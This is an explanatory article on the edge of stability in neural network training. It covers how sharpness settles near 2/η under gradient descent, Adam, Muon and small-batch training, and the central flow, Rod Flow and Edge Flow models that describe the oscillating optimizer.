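This calculation assumes that the divisors are constant, but Adam keeps updating them. Cohen and colleagues confirmed the threshold for a "frozen" Adam with fixed divisors, then found that real Adam settles at the same value. With frozen divisors, the ordinary sharpness mostly stops rising at the edge, but with real Adam it usually keeps rising. When the swings grow, the gradients grow too, so Adam divides by larger numbers. This shortens its steps and makes training stable again without lowering the ordinary sharpness. Adam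 can therefore enter sharper regions that gradient descent cannot, and when the two trained at comparable speeds, Adam ended up in much sharper regions.

In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) proved that this feedback pushes training back towards the edge on some simple quadratic losses. They also found that the 2022 measure, preconditioned sharpness, can stay well above its threshold, especially without momentum, because the weights may hardly move in the most curved direction. The curvature along the rescaled gradient stayed much closer to the threshold, in networks as large as GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model.

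### Muon and other non-Euclidean methods

Muon, a popular recent optimizer, builds on spectral gradient descent, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and limits how strongly a step can change that layer's output. Islamov and colleagues define a generalized sharpness for such methods, each of which has its own norm, or measure of step length. It is the largest value of dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian and d can be any step of length 1 in that norm. When the norm is ordinary Euclidean length, this is the usual sharpness.

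The loss falls in a step exactly when the average curvature along that step, suitably defined, is below 2/η. So if the loss keeps going up and down, this average must keep crossing 2/η. In their experiments, the generalized sharpness, which is the curvature in the worst direction, settled at or slightly above 2/η, though this does not follow from the argument about the average. For spectral gradient descent on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η. The generalized sharpness values are estimates, because finding the worst direction exactly is infeasible for several of the norms.

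The explanation was incomplete. On a quadratic loss, ordinary gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. For the other methods, Islamov and colleagues could prove only that they diverge from some starting point, although divergence looked typical in their experiments. They left open whether it is typical in general.

In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) showed in October that the stronger statement is false in general. It holds for every quadratic loss only if the norm is ordinary distance or a stretched version of it. With other norms, different directions can become unstable at different step sizes. In one of their two-dimensional examples, instability begins at a step size of 4/3, but about a third of starting directions still lead to the minimum until the step size reaches 2. The generalized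 sharpness therefore determines only the first of possibly many edges. Their proofs assume a smooth norm, which excludes Muon's, so it remains unexplained why divergence looked typical in the experiments.

### Does low sharpness help?

A large step size keeps the sharpness low, and many researchers believe that networks in flat regions of the loss perform better on new data. The 2021 paper did not claim this. In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton tested the idea by training a VGG network on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 99% of the training images correctly.

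Larger step sizes reduced the sharpness whether each step used 100 images or 5,000. With 100 images, they also improved accuracy on new images, but with 5,000, the accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain step size even though the sharpness kept falling. Some pairs of small-batch and large-batch runs had similar sharpness but clearly different accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat regions, always lowered the sharpness but improved accuracy only with small batches.

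Conversely, adding batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved accuracy at large step sizes without consistently lowering the sharpness. These experiments cover few networks, but they include clear counterexamples, which are enough to show that sharpness alone does not determine how well a network generalizes.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, looked for another benefit of large steps. The neural tangent kernel is a table that shows, for every pair of training examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Networks learn fastest along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, so a network is well adapted to its task if these line up with the correct answers.

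Larger step sizes produced kernels that were better aligned with the correct answers, even when all runs stopped at about the same loss. Alignment improved mainly while the sharpness was falling. In one network, it rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step in those periods, and by at most 0.0003 per step while the sharpness was rising. The timing alone could be a coincidence, but alignment also increased when smooth training included a penalty on sharpness, and a mathematical analysis of a two-layer linear network supports a causal link. The edge of stability may therefore affect what a network learns as well as where in the loss landscape it ends up.

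### Small batches

The main objection to these findings is that engineers normally train with small random batches, which usually keep the sharpness below 2/η. The smaller the batches, the lower the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021, warning that their precise rule applies only to full-batch training and that with small batches the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. They did find that small-batch training behaves somewhat similarly, in that a typical step sometimes raised the expected loss, while a smaller step from the same point would have consistently lowered it.

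In their 2022 study of Adam, Cohen and his coauthors found a similar pattern on a more realistic task, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The preconditioned sharpness nearly reached the full-batch threshold at the largest batch size and was progressively further below it at smaller batch sizes.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed measuring a different quantity, Batch Sharpness. A small-batch step follows the gradient of one batch's loss, so the relevant curvature is that of the same loss along its own gradient. Batch Sharpness averages this curvature over all possible batches, giving more weight to those with larger gradients. In their experiments, it rose to 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size, while the ordinary sharpness settled at a lower value.

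That alone would not prove that training is at the edge of stability, because random batches make the weights jitter even where the loss is nearly flat. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore raised the step size or reduced the batch size in the middle of training. When they did this before Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, the jitter grew but training stayed stable, whereas afterwards the same changes made the loss shoot up. This is good evidence that Batch Sharpness marks a real limit on stability, although the networks were small and the training sets had at most 32,000 images.

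According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), with momentum, Batch Sharpness settles at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, where β is the share of each step carried over into the next. If β is 0.9, the two levels differ by a factor of 19. The higher level matches the full-batch threshold for momentum that Cohen and colleagues confirmed in 2021.

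None of this explains how far the ordinary sharpness falls below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap:

ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, β (no relation to momentum) is how strongly the swings reduce the sharpness, and σ² is the variance of the batch noise along the most curved direction. The noise keeps the weights swinging even when the sharpness is below 2/η, and these swings hold the sharpness down, so it stops rising before it reaches that threshold. Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ², which doubles the gap if nothing else changes. With the full dataset there is no noise, so the gap disappears and the 2021 rule applies again.

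Liao and colleagues report that the formula matches measured gaps in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10. However, α, β and σ² depend on the training path, so an engineer would have to measure them during a run. For full-batch gradient descent, the step size alone predicts where the sharpness will settle.

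## Central flows: equations for an oscillating optimizer

The 2021 experiments did not explain why wide swings along the most curved direction bring the sharpness down instead of growing forever, as they would on a bowl-shaped loss. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained this in *Self-Stabilization* using a term that optimization theory usually leaves out.

### Self-stabilization

To the usual approximation by slope and curvature, Damian and colleagues added the next term, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the weights are swinging around a central point w̄ and are now at a distance x from it along the most curved direction, u. The gradient there is approximately

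∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is the gradient at the central point, which would move the weights even without swings. The second moves the weights back across the valley, causing the swings. The third contains ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness, which points in the direction where the sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent subtracts η times the whole expression, so every step on the loss also includes a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx².

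Because x is squared, swings in either direction lower the sharpness, and doubling a swing quadruples the effect. The sharpness therefore barely changes when the swings are small and drops abruptly when they are large.

A toy loss with two weights, L = ½sx², shows the effect. The loss forms a valley with its floor at x = 0, and s is the curvature across the valley. The slope in the s direction is ½x², which is zero on the floor and 2 at x = 2 or x = −2. From either of those points, one step with a step size of 0.1 lowers s by 0.2, moving the weights to where the valley is wider.

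Damian and colleagues reduced the process to two equations. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Then

x_{t+1} ≈ −(1 + ηy_t)x_t
y_{t+1} ≈ y_t + η(α − ½βx_t²)

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While the swings are small, the sharpness climbs by about ηα per step. When the sharpness is above the threshold, y is positive and the swings grow exponentially. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. Once it is below the threshold, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. The smoothed version of these equations is equivalent to a standard model of predators and prey, whose populations rise and fall in cycles without growing out of control.

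They named this feedback self-stabilization, a term Cohen suggested. They also proved, under certain conditions, that gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one direction is unstable.

The argument does not depend on any special property of neural networks. In the Lund talk, Cohen described self-stabilization as generic behaviour of gradient descent and progressive sharpening as the distinctive feature of deep learning. On this account, gradient descent keeps the curvature small by oscillating, so textbook theory reverses cause and effect when it says gradient descent works because the curvature is already small.

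### Deriving the central flow

Several directions are usually at the edge of stability at once, and their swings interact, often chaotically. Cohen and colleagues therefore stopped trying to predict individual swings and asked where the weights go on average.

Before training reaches the edge of stability, gradient descent closely follows the gradient flow, dw/dt = −η∇L(w), a differential equation in which the weights move downhill continuously and one unit of time corresponds to one step. At the edge, the two paths separate because the gradient flow lacks the oscillations that hold down the sharpness in gradient descent.

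To correct it, Cohen and colleagues averaged the three-term gradient over the swings. The weights swing equally far to both sides, so x averages to zero and the second term disappears. The third term remains because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², that is, the variance of the swings, the average path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The swings thus act as a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Under this equation, the sharpness changes at the rate

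dS/dt = η⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results, and ‖∇S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇S. The first part of the rate is progressive sharpening, and the second is the reduction caused by the swings. They cancel for exactly one value:

σ² = 2⟨−∇L, ∇S⟩/‖∇S‖²

This value equals 2α/β, the square of the swing at which the sharpness stops rising in the earlier model. Inserting it gives the central flow for one unstable direction.

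For example, a network with two weights might have ∇L = (−3, −4) and ∇S = (2, 0). The descent direction −∇L is (3, 4), and its dot product with ∇S is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6. Since ‖∇S‖² is 4, σ² is 2 × 6/4 = 3. The penalty ½σ²∇S is then (3, 0), so the sum in the square brackets is ∇L + (3, 0) = (0, −4). The weights move along (0, 4), the part of the descent direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged.

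In general, too, the central flow removes from the descent direction whatever would raise the sharpness above 2/η and follows the rest. The loss never rises along the central flow, but falls more slowly than under the gradient flow from the same point. In the example, it falls at a rate of 16η instead of 25η. If the descent direction would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the central flow becomes the gradient flow again.

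This derivation assumes that the sharpness stays at 2/η, which self-stabilization explains separately. The central flow also predicts the path and the size of the swings, which experiments can check.

### Several directions and the loss curve

When several directions are at the edge, a table of variances and covariances, Σ, replaces the single number σ². Cohen and colleagues require that no curvature rise above 2/η, that the swings occur only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and that Σ be a valid covariance table, with no negative variances. These conditions determine Σ, which a computer can find at each moment by solving a small optimization problem. In one run with a step size of 0.01, a vision transformer reached the edge in one direction at about step 2,900 and in a second at about step 3,600, and the central flow kept each curvature from rising above 2/η once it reached that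 value.

The flow also explains how the loss can go up and down yet fall in the long run. The weights bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along near the floor, where the loss is lower. Averaged over the swings, the training loss is approximately

loss along the central flow + (total variance of the swings)/η

The loss along the central flow falls steadily, and the optimizer's oscillations add to it. For instance, with a step size of 0.01 and a total variance of 0.0001, the oscillations add 0.01 to the loss. An engineer can approximate the loss along the central flow by averaging the weights over recent steps or by reducing the step size at the end of training.

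The equations also separate two effects of the step size. A larger η moves the weights faster along their path, but it also changes which path they can take by lowering the limit 2/η. In the full-batch experiments, the gain in speed usually outweighed the effect of the tighter limit.

### Tests on six kinds of network

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on six kinds of network. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four categories. The other three, an LSTM, a transformer and a newer design called Mamba, learned to sort sequences of eight numbers, usually from 1,000 examples. They trained each network with both squared error and cross-entropy.

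Cohen and his coauthors took 10 to 15 ordinary steps, then ran the optimizer and its central flow from the same weights. They measured the distance between the two and compared the predicted swing sizes and smoothed loss with the real ones. The distance generally stayed small, while the optimizer's distance from the gradient flow grew large. In a stretch of the vision transformer run with three directions at the edge of stability, the flow predicted the variance of the swings in each direction, although the individual swings looked erratic. The paper graphs individual runs but gives no overall error figure, so it is hard to say exactly how good the fit is. But matching the path of all the weights is a much stricter test than matching a loss curve, which many paths could produce.

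### RMSProp and acceleration via regularization

Cohen and colleagues used the same method to study RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They began with a simplified version that has one step size for all the weights, η/√ν, where ν is a running average of the squared length of the gradient.

As with Adam, the steps shrink as the oscillations grow. The central flow shows that the actual step size at the edge of stability averages 2/S, where S is the sharpness. This is the largest stable step size at the current weights, and the optimizer reaches it without computing the sharpness.

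The η that the engineer chooses therefore sets the strength of the sharpness penalty rather than directly setting the size of the steps. A larger η often slows progress at first, because more of each step goes into reducing sharpness. But if the sharpness falls from 100 to 50, the largest stable step doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, and training speeds up. Cohen and colleagues call this "acceleration via regularization". To test it, they removed the penalty from the flow while keeping the step size at 2/S. The altered flow made faster progress at first but fell behind later, because it entered sharper regions where it had to take smaller steps.

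Full RMSProp has a separate step size for each weight. At the edge, these step sizes usually settle at values that depend only on the current weights. Cohen and colleagues proved that the settled values solve an optimization problem: among all step sizes that keep training stable, they minimize

(sum of 1/step size over all weights) + (1/η²) × (speed at which the loss falls)

The first part favours large steps, which makes sense, but the second is a flaw because minimizing it slows training. At points along several runs, Cohen and colleagues calculated how fast the loss would fall with different step sizes. Step sizes based on the first part alone would reduce the loss faster than RMSProp's. RMSProp's step sizes usually did better than gradient descent with its largest stable step, but not always, especially when η was small.

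### Limits of the central flow

Cohen and colleagues justify the derivation with experiments rather than a proof, and they do not know the exact conditions under which it holds. It covers only full-batch training, and their paper did not include momentum. It also does not explain why progressive sharpening happens, or how reducing the sharpness changes what a network learns.

Calculating the flow also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and his coauthors divide the time of one training step into four parts, and for each part they need the directions in which the loss curves most, along with third derivatives of the loss. The computation grows with the square of the number of directions at the edge of stability, so they could only test small networks on small datasets. They argue that larger networks should behave the same way, because researchers have seen the edge of stability at large scale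 too. That is reasonable, but those observations don't show that the central flow accurately tracks large networks once they reach the edge.

The central flow matches real training less closely as the step size increases. At very large step sizes, real training sometimes diverges partway through, which never happens under the central flow. The match is also often worse with cross-entropy than with squared error, because large spikes and effects beyond the third-order term are more common. Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this difference.

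The theory also requires a loss with smooth third derivatives, but ReLU, a common activation function, has a kink at zero. All the main experiments used smooth activations, and when Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a smooth activation into ReLU, the flow became less accurate.

### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

In 2026, other researchers proposed models that take less computation or describe the swings in more detail, building on code that Cohen and colleagues had released. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Its centre moves according to the average gradient at the two ends, and a separate equation governs its length and direction. The model doesn't need a rule that keeps the sharpness at 2/η, because on simple losses that threshold follows from the equations.

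Regis and Chewi compared Rod Flow with the central flow on three small networks. Rod Flow was more accurate on a convolutional network but somewhat less accurate on a fully connected network and a transformer. They started both flows only after training had settled at the edge, which avoided the turbulent period when training first reaches it.

That choice hid a weakness, which Marion (2026) showed in *Edge Flow* by starting Rod Flow earlier on a small network. The sharpness drifted well past the threshold, as it does under gradient flow. Before the swings begin, the ordinary downhill gradient determines the rod's length, so crossing the threshold does not make the rod grow exponentially.

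Edge Flow has one equation each for the centre, the direction and the size of the swings. The third is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so the swings grow above the threshold and shrink below it. They take time to respond, and the sharpness therefore overshoots 2/η and oscillates before settling, as it does in real training. The central flow misses this because it holds the sharpness at 2/η from the moment it arrives. In its simplest form, Edge Flow costs about three times as much as gradient descent.

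Over longer periods, Edge Flow has no clear advantage in accuracy. Marion compared the two flows' full paths on only one convolutional network with squared error, and the paths stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent's. Edge Flow also follows only one direction of oscillation, while the central flow can represent several at once.

Momentum was the next gap to close. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, extended their model to Adam and other methods by letting the rod describe both the weights and the running average of the gradients. Later, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed how the two approaches fit together. They start from a function of two points, introduced by Litman and called the edge coupling:

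L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

This function is flat exactly at the points where gradient descent stays still and at the pairs of points between which it alternates forever. Regis and Chewi derived both flows from the function.

The flows differ in how much they average out. The weights switch sides of a centre at every step, the swings grow and shrink over many steps, and the centre drifts even more slowly. Rod Flow averages out only the switching, so it can show the swings growing and shrinking, whereas the central flow averages out both and keeps only the drift. This makes the central flow simpler for studying where training goes in the long run, but Rod Flow or Edge Flow is better for studying a spike in the loss.

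Regis and Chewi also correct the error in the original Rod Flow, so the new version follows training as it reaches the edge. They derive central flows for momentum and Adam too, which removes one of the limits of the 2024 work.

### Has the theory produced a better algorithm?

None of these models has yet led to a better way to train large networks. Cohen replied in Lund that understanding has to come first, and that working on the foundations now will have the greatest effect on practice in the long run.

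The analysis of RMSProp gives this reply some support, since it identified a specific flaw in a widely used kind of method. But calculating the better step sizes means solving an optimization problem that involves the Hessian, and solving it at every step of ordinary training would require far too much computation.

Marion came closer to a practical method. Edge Flow suggested that the loss spikes when training reaches the edge because the centre moves in steps that are too coarse. On a small network trained on 400 images, finer steps suppressed the spike. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent diverged, while a version of Edge Flow that divided each step into four remained stable. That version takes about twelve times as much computation per step as gradient descent, so Marion suggests using the finer steps only around when training reaches the edge.
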